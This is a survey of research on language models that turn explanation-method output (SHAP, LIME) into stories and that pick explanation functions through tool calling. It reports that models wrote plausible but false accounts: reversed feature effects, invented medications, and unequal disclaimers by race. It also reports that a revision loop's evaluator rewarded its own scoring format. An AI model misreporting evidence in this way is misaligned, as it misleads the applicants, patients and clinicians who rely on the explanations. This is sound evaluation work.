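| 5 hand-written, 5 bootstrapped | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 14.69 |

The samples improved the style but made the texts less accurate. The Grader accepted every text as accurate when there were no samples, and about 78% when there were five hand-written ones. The total score still rose, because conciseness gained three points while accuracy lost almost one. A bank would probably not accept that trade-off, but Zytek and colleagues let users change the weights.

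The advantage of bootstrapped samples is doubtful. The per-dataset accuracy grades for the two best settings average 3.21, well below the 3.80 in the overall results. The higher figure apparently leaves out some datasets, perhaps those for which the software found no samples that the Grader would accept. If so, the bootstrapped samples did not improve accuracy, since a single hand-written sample scored 3.29.

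Some of the lost accuracy came from grading errors. The Grader gave a zero to a correct sentence about why a mushroom was probably poisonous. It also rejected every text in a set about malware in PDF files, possibly because phrases like "larger file size" can't be checked without knowing the size of other files. In a trial with a much smaller language model, Mistral 7B, fluency stayed high at 3.91 out of 4, but accuracy fell to 0.98.

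Explingo's developers think some added assumptions are acceptable. They would like a future version to explain that a house built in 1930 is worth more because older houses have better materials and a unique history. That might help a buyer understand the market, but the model has no information about materials unless its features include them. The developers did not test Explingo on users, and they suggest trying it in real decisions next.

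### What newer language models changed

Language models now misread tables, as GPT-4 did with the rented home, much less often. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van Den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used an extended XAIstories prompt to have five language models explain unfavourable predictions about credit, work or education for 400 people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated feature values correctly 98.9% of the time, and GPT-4.1 99.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether a feature had helped or hurt 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4%, and the small GPT-4o-mini only 71.2%.

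Most of the remaining errors were what Van Den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In 86% of the errors about direction, the language model presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 stories because it associated longer experience with "stability and commitment". More women than men were in that range, so GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

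Sometimes a model's top features don't support its decision. For a third of the pupils assigned to remedial classes, all three top features pointed toward passing. The threshold for assignment was a predicted 10% risk of failing, so the accurate explanation was probably that these pupils' strengths had not lowered their risk enough. Two models from the company Mistral instead generated explanations that presented the strengths as weaknesses. For pupils who had never failed a class, the explanations cited "challenges in the past".

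Even the accurate models treated groups differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer to 38% of its stories for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, saying that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The disclaimers took up part of a 250-word limit, so non-white applicants learned less about their own cases when the prompt included their race. Leaving race out of the prompt fixed this, but did not stop the smaller models from writing plausible falsehoods. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers to keep applicants' data private may therefore give them less accurate stories.

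A language model can also write a good story without any explanation method. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) used two language models to rate 660 explanations. Including SHAP or LIME results improved only one of the ratings, and only slightly, while the choice of language model mattered far more. In the image survey, too, people liked GPT-4's stories nearly as much when it had not seen the counterfactual. High ratings for a story are therefore poor evidence that it gives the model's actual reasons.

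Recent user studies have mostly confirmed that people like the added text. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the charts as images. On five-point scales, people rated their own understanding 0.35 higher and their trust 0.26 higher with the text. The gains were largest for people with the least experience of such charts, but the study didn't test anyone with questions about the model. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people also found SHAP charts clearer with text written for their situation, while experts saw little difference between that and generic text. However, in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that 320 people followed GPT-4o's predictions more often when it justified them with stories,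 whether the predictions were right or wrong, and that their decisions were no more accurate.

### NEURON in intensive care

In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and explains each prediction to clinicians. Besides SHAP values, its language model receives the patient's measurements, the clinical notes from that stay, entries from a standard medical vocabulary, and a hand-made list of what counts as dangerous for each of 18 measurements. Ordinary code writes the parts about the SHAP values and measurements to reduce invented details. The language model then combines everything into an overall interpretation.

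The researchers compared these narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP output. A second language model scored both from 0 to 1.

| Quality | SHAP text | NEURON narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Overall average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The two were almost equal in faithfulness, and more than half of the overall gap comes from sensemaking, which the researchers defined partly as "constructing an interpretive narrative". A list of SHAP values can't do that. The narratives also drew on the notes and medical knowledge, so the result doesn't show the effect of the story form alone. The 30 repetitions behind each score add little, because the system regenerated its narrative from the same patient data each time. This tests whether the output is stable, not whether it suits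 different patients.

In a sample narrative, the language model attributes low blood oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs and recommends more breathing support. A SHAP value for blood oxygen is not evidence that the treatment would help, though a doctor might well agree with the language model. The prompt also forbids mentioning SHAP or the model's internal workings, which makes it harder to tell which claims in the final interpretation come from the model and which come from the notes.

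The language model still added outside information despite strict rules. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a smaller model, it sometimes reported that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the patient was not. They plan to have clinicians evaluate the narratives, which they recommend using alongside SHAP.

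## Checking the stories against the numbers, from 2024

GPT-4's loan story described a renter as a homeowner, an error anyone can find by comparing the story with the applicant's details. But a bank that sends thousands of refusals can't have an employee check each one. Readers' ratings can't replace that check, because people like these stories whether or not they match the numbers. Since 2024, researchers have developed automatic checks.

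Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models*, reviewed systems in which a language model puts an existing explanation into words, and sorted the ways of evaluating the results into three dimensions. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, list these as faithfulness to the explanation method, quality of the language, and usefulness to people. Faithfulness is the one that researchers measure most often, according to Van Den Bulck and colleagues. Two members of the group behind the review, Giorgi and Silvestri (2025), in *eXplainable AI Narratives*, write the task as

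$$e=g(f,x), \qquad \varepsilon=h(p,x,e)$$

where *f* is the predictive model, *x* is the applicant's data, and *g* is the explanation method, which produces the explanation *e*. The language model *h* turns the prompt *p*, the data and the explanation into the narrative $\varepsilon$. It never has access to *f*.

### Turning a story back into a table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, built such a test. One language model writes a narrative about the four features with the largest SHAP values. Its prompt asks it to make clear how important each feature was and in which direction it pushed the prediction, and to suggest briefly why. A second language model, GPT-4o, then reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values. For each feature it finds, it records:

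- the **rank**, or place in the order of importance, ignoring plus and minus signs;
- the **sign**, which is positive if the feature raised the predicted probability and negative if it lowered it;
- the **value**, such as two goals, if the narrative gives a number;
- the **assumption**, or general reason that the narrative offers for the feature's effect, if there is one.

Ordinary code compares the ranks, signs and values with the original table. The language model only has to read, whereas Explingo's Grader also had to judge whether a text was accurate. For each of the three items, the agreement is

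$$A=\frac{1}{n-n_{\varnothing}}\sum_{j:\,x_j\neq\varnothing}\delta(x_j,x_j^{*})$$

Here *n* is the number of features in the narrative, $x_j$ is what GPT-4o extracted for feature *j*, $x_j^{*}$ is the correct entry, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out the $n_{\varnothing}$ features for which the narrative gives no such information.

He and Martens print a narrative about whether a student will pass an exam, and it contains several mistakes. It gives 5 instead of 4 for how often the student goes out, assigns weekend drinking a positive influence instead of a negative one, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. If the narrative states all four values, the scores are as follows.

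| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going out | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Past failures | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Weekend drinking | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Fourth feature | Right | Right | Right |
| Agreement | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

One swap affects two ranks, so it carries twice the penalty of a reversed sign, even though the reversed sign would probably mislead a student more.

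Value agreement also depends on how the formula treats values the narrative leaves out. Suppose the narrative gave the wrong number for going out and described the other three features only in words. The formula counts only stated values, so it would give 0 out of 1. He and Martens changed it to count unstated values as correct, which would give 3 out of 4. With their version, a narrative containing no numbers gets a perfect score for value agreement.

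### How far to trust the extraction

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues first tested whether the method catches bad narratives. They shuffled the SHAP values among the four features, had GPT-4o write narratives from the shuffled tables, and compared the narratives with the original tables. The method flagged all 60 narratives for at least one error in rank or sign.

They then tried 60 narratives they had written themselves. The method flagged eight. Seven of these contained a real mistake or were too ambiguous to settle, and one was a false alarm. The researchers did not separately verify the 52 unflagged narratives, but assumed they were correct because the method had missed nothing in the first test. On that assumption, the method wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct narratives.

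That first test was easy to pass, because shuffling a table usually creates several errors and the method had to find only one to flag the narrative. The result is good evidence that the method catches badly wrong narratives, but weaker evidence that it would catch a single reversed sign. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call for more thorough experiments to determine the error rates.

They then compared four language models with human writers on 60 predictions about football, credit and school results. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement over four runs. The last column comes from a further experiment with altered SHAP tables.

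| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value | Sign, after altering the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.29–0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Mistral Large | 0.84–0.87 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.15–0.18 |
| People | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 | – |

With ordinary tables, the language models matched people on signs and copied values slightly more accurately, but most were worse at conveying the order of importance. Rank agreement was lower for all four language models when a shorter prompt gave the same data with less detailed instructions, in one case 0.64 instead of 0.82.

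The human narratives did not change between runs, so their scores varied only because GPT-4o extracted different things from the same text. Their rank agreement changed by 0.03, so differences of that size between language models may be noise.

### Signs that the language models changed back

For the last column, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of importance in each table and flipped every sign. A table might show, for example, that scoring goals had reduced a football team's chance of having the man of the match. The researchers gave the language models these tables with the usual instructions, then compared the narratives with the original tables.

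By this measure, a language model that followed the altered table would get almost every sign wrong. Ordinary mistakes should raise sign agreement to about 4%. Actual agreement was between 15% and 31%, so the language models had often restored the original sign.

The language models still stated about 98% of the feature values correctly and followed the reversed order of importance nearly every time, so they do not seem to have misread the tables in general. They mainly changed the signs. In the school data, they did this most often for the number of classes a student had previously failed, though it is hard to think of a reason why failing classes would help someone pass.

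Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that the language models relied on their general knowledge instead of a table that contradicted it, a tendency other researchers had already found in question answering. Some of the restored signs could also be extraction errors. GPT-4o has the same general knowledge when it extracts signs as when it writes, so it may give an unclear sentence about goals the expected sign. Because the validation tests covered whole narratives, they can't rule this out.

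Reversing every sign is an extreme test, but a real table can also contain a surprising sign, which may be its most useful information. Suppose a bank's records are faulty and its model has learned that people who missed past payments are safer borrowers. SHAP would give missed payments a negative contribution to the predicted risk, and an analyst who noticed this could find the fault. If the language model writes that the missed payments counted against the applicant, the story sounds sensible and nobody investigates.

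In the German credit data, Van Den Bulck and colleagues found three entries that sound bad but counted in applicants' favour: a "critical" credit history, no checking account, and no or unknown savings. GPT-4o-mini never described their effect correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. Some of the code descriptions in this dataset are known to be wrong, so anyone who sees a "critical" history counting in an applicant's favour should check the labels. Readers of GPT-4o-mini's stories would never see that result.

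Across all the decisions in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented 3% of favourable features as reasons for the unfavourable outcome, compared with 51% to 59% for the smaller models.

### Reasons that no table contains

Comparing a narrative with the SHAP table does not test the narrative's assumptions. For example, one football narrative explained the effect of shots on goal by assuming that more attempts indicate "a more aggressive and dominant performance".

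Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable assumptions with perplexity, the measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* fragments, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the language model gives to fragment *i* after reading the ones before it. If every fragment had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Language models learn from text in which people mostly write sensible things, so a false statement should be harder to predict. "Exercise is unhealthy" does have almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

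The measure also worked on isolated sentences. The researchers rewrote 47 assumptions from narratives by hand to make them less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them and fell slightly for the other five.

The perplexity measure failed on the narratives written from altered tables. These should have contained stranger assumptions, since the language models had to justify stranger claims, but average perplexity fell in every run for Llama and Mistral and did not rise consistently for GPT-4o or Claude. A person making a sentence unreasonable may reverse its meaning, whereas a language model given an absurd sign to explain generates the most plausible explanation it can. He and Martens tried the measure again in a pilot experiment, found nothing they could interpret, and dropped it.

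Perplexity has other weaknesses as a test of explanations. Cedro and Martens point out that repetition lowers it, and that tautological text that explains nothing can score as well as a real explanation, or better.

Comparing narratives with human-written ones does not solve the problem either. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used software that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. For 42 of the 60 human narratives, the closest match was GPT-4o's narrative about the same case. But reversing the order and signs in the SHAP table reduced the average similarity by only about 0.01, from roughly 0.93. A narrative in which goals hurt the team uses most of the same words as one in which they help.

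### Sending the story back for revision

He and Martens used the extraction method to correct narratives as well as score them. Their system has up to four components, which they call agents:

- The **narrator** writes the narrative and revises it.
- The **faithful evaluator** extracts the ranks, signs and values, compares them with the SHAP table, and reports which features contain which kind of error.
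- The **faithful critic** looks up the correct entries and tells the narrator what to change.
- The **coherence agent** suggests ways to make the text flow better.

If the evaluator finds an error in the savings value, it reports only that the value is wrong, and the critic adds the correct number. In one version, the critic's instructions come straight from simple rules, and in another a language model condenses them first.

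The researchers tested five designs. The Basic Design has only the narrator and the evaluator. The Critic and Critic-Rule Designs each add one of the two critics, and the Coherent and Coherent-Rule Designs add the coherence agent as well. In each test, one of five language models filled every role that needed a language model.

The tests covered 100 predictions about credit, school results, football, diabetes and strokes. All started from the same narratives, written by an older DeepSeek model. He and Martens had generated four sets and chose the worst, to leave more room for improvement. About 30 of the 100 narratives in that set contained an error. The system then ran for three rounds, but the first only checked the starting narratives, so it could revise each one twice.

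The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still contained an error at the end, according to the evaluator. The number after the slash is for a variant in which all five language models extract the information and the majority decides.

| Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 14 / 15 | 21 / 7 | 23 / 15 |
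| Critic | 9 / 6 | 9 / 7 | 5 / 9 | 8 / 3 | 13 / 7 |
| Critic-Rule | 8 / 6 | 10 / 8 | 7 / 7 | 5 / 8 | 12 / 8 |
| Coherent | 28 / 23 | 25 / 17 | 21 / 23 | 47 / 40 | 28 / 26 |
| Coherent-Rule | 25 / 20 | 24 / 14 | 24 / 32 | 41 / 39 | 35 / 27 |

The best result with a single evaluator came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Basic Design, where unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two, a 90% reduction. Claude and GPT-5 could apparently correct errors using the SHAP table in their prompt, while DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama did better when the critic gave them the right answer. The rule-based critic performed about as well as the language-model critic and was cheaper to run.

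The loop also helped when a feature's SHAP value had a surprising sign. One starting narrative described a student's lack of family support as a disadvantage, although its SHAP value was positive. Claude's revisions corrected errors like this, and by the end every sign the evaluator extracted in the Basic Design was correct.

The coherence agent undid most of these gains. With Mistral, it left more unfaithful narratives than there were at the start. Some of its suggestions were good, such as deleting "slightly" from a sentence about the most influential factor. But it also recommended grouping all the favourable features, which changed the order readers would use to infer their importance. Sometimes it suggested reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. He and Martens judged from examples that the text generally read better, but they had no measure of how much.

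Majority voting usually helped, and in the best case left only one unfaithful narrative. But it made results worse for DeepSeek in four of the five designs. DeepSeek was the best at extracting information from difficult narratives, but the other models could outvote it. DeepSeek alone would have been right in 13 of 18 cases where the vote went wrong.

For most of the language models, ten rounds brought little improvement over three. Longer narratives were harder to get right. In the Critic-Rule Design, GPT-5's final rank accuracy was 0.97 with four features and 0.83 with eight.

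### The evaluator that also keeps the score

In He and Martens' system, the faithful evaluator finds the errors, determines whether a narrative needs another revision, and gives the final score. If it misses an error, the narrator receives no feedback on it and the narrative counts as faithful. The 90% reduction therefore covers only errors that this evaluator can detect.

The researchers checked the flagged narratives by hand and found that some were correct, so the reported scores are somewhat too low. They did not check the unflagged narratives for errors, justifying this by citing the 60 shuffled narratives that the earlier method had caught. But those narratives usually had several errors each, while a revised one may have a single subtle error left.

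Using one evaluator for both jobs also rewards text that is easy to extract information from. A football narrative described one feature's effect as "slight" and another's as "minor", which left their order unclear. Claude changed the wording to "the second most impactful factor" and "the third most important feature". The new wording probably helps readers too, but some of the improvement in the score comes from clearer phrasing rather than corrected errors.

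Majority voting is only a partial remedy. Most of the voters did not write the narrative, but their verdict both guides the revisions and determines the score. A fairer test would have the finished narratives scored by a language model or person that had no part in the revisions.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* describes XstrAI, a system that separates the two jobs. It writes different narratives for patients, clinicians and data scientists from the same SHAP values. An internal reviewer can request up to two revisions, and outside evaluators assess the result. In one case, the reviewer rejected a narrative for a patient because it listed every top feature as a reason for predicting a stroke, although high blood pressure and gender had pushed the prediction away from stroke. The evaluators preferred XstrAI's narratives for patients and clinicians to those of 11 alternatives, but a single prompt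 that named the audience did better for data scientists.

### Whether everyone gets an equally good story

Van Den Bulck and colleagues also used a separate extractor, a Grok model that read narratives written by other companies' language models. They checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. The other six showed no pattern by social group, which mattered because the study asked whether some groups receive worse explanations than others.

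Its 400 cases were split evenly among credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. The predictive models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age or race. The researchers tested three versions of the language model's prompt. One gave the person's real attributes, another left them out, and a third changed one of them, for example by describing a woman as a man. A difference between groups that persists when the attributes are hidden must come from something else in people's profiles, while any change in the narrative when only the attribute changes is due to that attribute.

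They compared faithfulness, coverage (which features a narrative mentions) and tone. To measure tone, software counts positive and negative words from a fixed list and calculates

$$S=\frac{n_{\text{pos}}-n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}}+n_{\text{neg}}}$$

A narrative with 12 positive and 6 negative words gets 0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1.

After correcting for the large number of comparisons, the researchers found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, 34 in coverage and 6 in tone.

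| Measure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | GPT-4o-mini names the right top feature in credit decisions | 65% for women, 90% for men |
| Coverage | Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentions features outside the top three to non-white law applicants | 14.7% of them with race in the prompt, 28.0% without |
| Tone | GPT-4.1 writes to pupils assigned to remedial classes | 0.37 for boys, 0.44 for girls |

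The differences in faithfulness came from people's profiles. GPT-4o-mini tended to name the checking account as the most important feature whatever its SHAP value, and this happened to be right for more of the men than the women. Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in faithfulness because they made few errors.

Most differences in coverage and tone came from the protected attributes themselves. When the researchers relabelled girls as boys, GPT-4.1's average tone for them dropped from 0.44 to 0.36. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health to 28% of the pupils in poor health and only 2% of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it presented health as affecting the outcome, although the researchers had stated in the prompt that the predictive model had not used it.

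The tone result is the hardest to interpret. A gap of 0.07 might be too small for a pupil to notice. The word list was made for product reviews, so it scores "risk" as negative even in "bad credit risk", the name of the outcome. Nobody asked the recipients how the narratives affected them.

Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt removed most of the differences in coverage and tone, but it also made GPT-4o-mini more likely to misstate employees' details. The model sometimes replaced them with details typical of people who had been promoted, and told employees with outside job offers that they had received few. It did this in 20 of 38 cases without the protected attributes and in 6 with them. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, with the attributes withheld, showed no significant difference between groups on any measure. The study used 100 people per dataset, so it could have missed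 smaller differences.

### A faithful story from a wrong table

All these checks assume that the SHAP table is right. In Giorgi and Silvestri's notation, the checks compare the narrative $\varepsilon$ with the explanation *e*, but don't test explainer fidelity, which is whether *e* describes the model *f*.

The experiment with altered tables shows that a narrative can be faithful to the table in its prompt without being true of the predictive model. The altered tables misdescribed the predictive model, so a narrative that repeated them accurately would have been false. When a language model restored a sign, it contradicted the table but was right about the predictive model, only because its general knowledge happened to agree with what the predictive model had learned. The same reliance on general knowledge produced false statements about the "critical" credit histories.

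A revision loop can't distinguish an error in the narrative from an error in the explanation it is checked against. If the explanation method gets a sign wrong and the narrator happens to write the correct one, the evaluator will report an error and send the narrative back until it matches the explanation.

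## Language models that choose and run the explanation method, from 2023

Users could not ask XAIstories questions, so it ran the same explanation method for every case. A system that takes questions needs a different computation for "Why?" than for "What if I had saved more?" TalkToModel chose the computation using a grammar and a language model trained on thousands of generated questions. Newer systems increasingly use tool calling, in which a developer describes each function in ordinary language and a general-purpose language model selects one and fills in its arguments, without training on the particular dataset.

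### One question, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks for a prediction for patient 81, and the model predicts diabetes. The doctor then types, "Which features mattered most for this patient?" SimXAI, which Nguyen and colleagues built to replace TalkToModel's conversational part, would handle the question roughly as follows.

Software sends the language model the question, the conversation so far and the descriptions of 11 functions. Each description gives the function's name, purpose, arguments and output. One function returns a prediction, and the other ten answer questions based on the IBM question bank, such as why the model being explained made a prediction or what would change it.

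The language model does not answer the doctor yet. It returns a function name with arguments:

`get_local_explanation(instance=81, prediction_label="diabetes")`

The number 81 isn't in the question, so the language model has to find it earlier in the conversation. If a required argument is missing there too, the system asks the user for it.

Ordinary software then runs the explanation method on the real diabetes model. In this invented case, it returns 0.21 for glucose, 0.09 for body mass index (BMI) and −0.04 for age. The language model receives these numbers and writes the reply, for example, "High glucose raised the predicted risk the most, followed by BMI. Age lowered it slightly."

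The language model chooses the computation and puts the result into words, but does not produce the numbers. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) divides the work the same way to reduce the risk of fabricated explanations.

### Where errors can still enter

| Error | What the doctor gets | How the doctor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | The most important features across all patients | The reply mentions that it covers all patients |
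| Wrong arguments | An explanation for patient 18 | The reply repeats the patient's number |
| Misreported result | A claim that age raised the risk | The SHAP values appear beside the text |
| No function call | The usual risk factors for diabetes | The screen lists the functions that ran |

An answer that the language model gives without calling a function may be the hardest kind of error to catch. Glucose and BMI are well-known risk factors, so a language model could name them from general knowledge and happen to match the SHAP ranking. The same answer would be wrong for a patient whose ranking differs. SimXAI lets the language model answer directly when no function seems necessary, which is reasonable for "What is BMI?" but not for a question about patient 81. TalkToModel largely avoided both this risk and the risk of misreporting results, because its answers came from programs and templates.

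Nguyen and colleagues measured two of these errors. SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of 462 stand-alone questions. In longer conversations that GPT-5.1 wrote, it did so for 92.5% of questions about a sentiment classifier and 96% of those about a heart-rate model. These scores cover only the choice of function, so an explanation of patient 18 would have counted as correct.

To test the wording, the researchers wrote correct function results for 71 questions and judged whether SimXAI's replies were faithful to them. The replies were faithful 93.6% of the time for sentiment and 91.5% for heart rate. If errors in choosing the function and errors in wording are independent, about 87% of the sentiment questions would get both the right function and a faithful reply. This estimate doesn't account for wrong function arguments.

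That is a disadvantage compared with templates, but participants who tried both systems needed only 1.32 messages per correct answer with SimXAI, versus 2.70 with the original TalkToModel. SimXAI used a fairly small language model, with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might make fewer mistakes.

### The Explainability Assistant

SimXAI replaces one part of an existing system. In September 2026, Krjutškov and colleagues presented the Explainability Assistant, a complete successor to TalkToModel. Users type into a web page and can switch between several language models during a conversation. A separate server holds the data, the predictive model and 20 functions.

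The chosen language model receives the question, the conversation history and a specification of each function. It must reply in a fixed format that lists the functions to run and includes a sentence about the plan, such as "I will predict the electricity consumption for sample ID 42". A user who had asked about sample 24 could spot the mistake. But the language model writes both the sentence and the list, and they might not match. The list is safer to check because the server runs the functions on it.

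| | TalkToModel | Explainability Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting questions | T5, fine-tuned on generated questions | A general-purpose language model |
| Restricting the output | A grammar with the dataset's feature names | A fixed format for function calls |
| Feature attribution | The best-scoring of four LIME versions and KernelSHAP | SHAP |
| Type of prediction | Categories | Categories or quantities |
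| Adding a dataset | Generate questions and train the parser | Edit the function specifications |

The Explainability Assistant drops one of TalkToModel's safeguards, the scoring of attributions for explainer fidelity. It always uses SHAP, and Krjutškov and colleagues describe no comparable test. The old score had serious weaknesses, and using one method throughout makes answers easier to compare, but users now have no indication of whether the SHAP values describe the model well.

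The new design is easier to move between datasets. Krjutškov and colleagues changed only the function specifications to adapt it to a decision tree for heart disease, trained on data from 303 patients. They did not test that version with health workers.

It may also protect confidential data. All functions run on the organisation's server, so the company that provides the language model receives only the question, the function specifications and, optionally, a summary of the results. A hospital could withhold the results, but then its own software would have to put them into words. The question itself may also be confidential, for instance if a doctor types in a patient's age and symptoms.

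### How accurate the function calls were

Krjutškov and colleagues tested four inexpensive language models on two sets of 100 questions. An answer counted as correct only if every function call matched the reference. For example, when the user had opened record 38 and then asked "What is the prediction and how to change it?", the model had to call functions for both a prediction and a counterfactual search on that record.

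| Language model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 79% |

The researchers compare the 94% with TalkToModel's 76.8% and attribute the improvement to both tool calling and better language models. With tool calling, the developers didn't have to build a grammar or train a parser, but it didn't guarantee higher accuracy. Llama and GPT-5-mini, given the same function specifications, did no better than the much older T5 had done on its own test.

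The test questions may also have been easier than real ones. Krjutškov and colleagues wrote 20 of them, which appear in both sets. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the other 160 from those examples, and the researchers checked and corrected them. People had rewritten TalkToModel's test questions, which probably made the wording more varied.

### Three specialists and an office building

In the main evaluation, the Explainability Assistant explained a model that predicts a building's hourly energy use from indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and the past hour's consumption. An energy company had trained the model by genetic programming, which generates many formulas, keeps those that fit best and recombines them. The researchers describe such models as hard for facility managers to interpret, although a short formula with three inputs might count as a glass-box model.

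Three energy specialists, each with 10 to 20 years of experience, answered five questions with a dashboard and then five similar ones with the Explainability Assistant. They had to find the prediction for a given hour, its error and the most influential feature, work out the effect of an indoor temperature of 20 degrees, and find another example of how the prediction could change. Both tools used the same model and explanation methods. This avoided a problem in the TalkToModel study, where the dashboard and the chatbot could disagree about the most important feature.

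The specialists got 93% right with the dashboard and 100% with the chatbot, a difference of one answer out of 15. When asked whether they would use each tool again, all three gave the chatbot the top rating of 5 and the dashboard ratings from 2 to 4. They also found the chatbot easier to use, although some liked the dashboard's visual overview.

The specialists always used the dashboard first, so they already knew the type of question when they reached the chatbot. Krjutškov and colleagues acknowledge this and the small number of participants. The study shows that specialists could use the system, but not that it works better than a dashboard.

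The researchers also write that their design emphasised appropriate reliance, meaning that people trust the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. The questions didn't measure that, and nobody had to decide whether to act on a forecast. The specialists' ratings of their trust in the chatbot ranged from 3 to 5. The researchers interpret this as healthy caution, but the study can't show whether it was, because it had no cases where the specialists could trust too much or too little.

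### ECHO and plans the user can edit

Tool calling becomes harder when a question needs several functions in the right order. *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) lets the user inspect and change the whole sequence before any function runs.

The ECHO system sends a question to three copies of GPT-4o mini, each set to vary its output by a different amount. Each copy drafts a plan and gives its reasons, and another call to the language model combines the drafts. The user can then add, remove or reorder steps, look up what each one does, and start the plan.

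When a user asked why a man named Bob was at risk of heart disease, only one of the three draft plans would have led to a correct answer, and the combined plan was the same as that draft. The example supports drafting more than one plan. However, the two bad drafts also came with plausible reasons, so a doctor who doesn't know the functions might have approved either.

ECHO creates some of its functions automatically from the code of the model it explains. If a movie recommender has code for rating a film, for example, ECHO turns it into a rating function, and a language model writes the function's description. Another function has the language model write a new Python program to search the data, so people can ask questions that no developer planned for, such as which patients have similar health markers. But such a program can run without an error message and still compute the wrong thing,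 as can a wrong parse in TalkToModel.

Vanbrabant and colleagues tried ECHO on a movie recommender, a decision tree for heart disease and a neural network that predicts whether students will pass mathematics. They left ECHO's plans unedited to see how it performed without help. In the school case, the network predicted that a student they had invented would fail, although the student's grades had always led to a pass in the data. ECHO ran LIME and SHAP, combined their results into an explanation, and added that the prediction's low certainty was a reason not to trust it. The researchers report selected conversations rather than an error rate, and plan a user study.

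Some of ECHO's explanations are less precise than those of older systems. To explain how to get a different outcome, ECHO looks for a similar past case with that outcome. A refused loan applicant might hear about an approved applicant who had more savings, a smaller loan and a different job, even if more savings alone would have been enough. Vanbrabant and colleagues concede that a better counterfactual explanation would change as little as possible.

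They also warn that the same correct plan can produce a wrong answer on another run, and suggest letting the language model try again until the answer is satisfactory. Nguyen and colleagues object that almost any plausible answer will satisfy the user. This seems true of a loan applicant or a patient, who asks because they don't know the reason. A developer who can read the intermediate results is better able to reject a wrong answer.

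### Questions about models that process text

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts TalkToModel to three neural networks that process text, where the features are words rather than columns such as income or age. One network detects offensive tweets, one answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and one sorts remarks in a conversation into types such as questions and requests. A user can ask which words mattered most or how to change the text to get a different label, and can also request a reason in plain language.

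InterroLang still turned questions into short programs. Its best parser was a small language model with added components for recognising the operation and its details. It correctly parsed 79% to 84% of the questions from the user study, compared with 67% to 73% for GPT-Neo, which has about 25 times as many parameters but had only 20 examples to work from.

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to check claims about COVID-19 or answer common-sense questions, interpret the user's questions about that output, and generate some of the explanations. Other explanations come from methods that use the model's internal calculations to score each word. LLMCheckup can also suggest what to ask next.

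LLMCheckup introduced a two-step method for interpreting questions. The language model first chooses an operation from a simplified list of them all, then uses detailed examples of that operation to fill in the rest. Guided decoding instead gives the model examples selected for their resemblance to the question, and these may not include the right operation.

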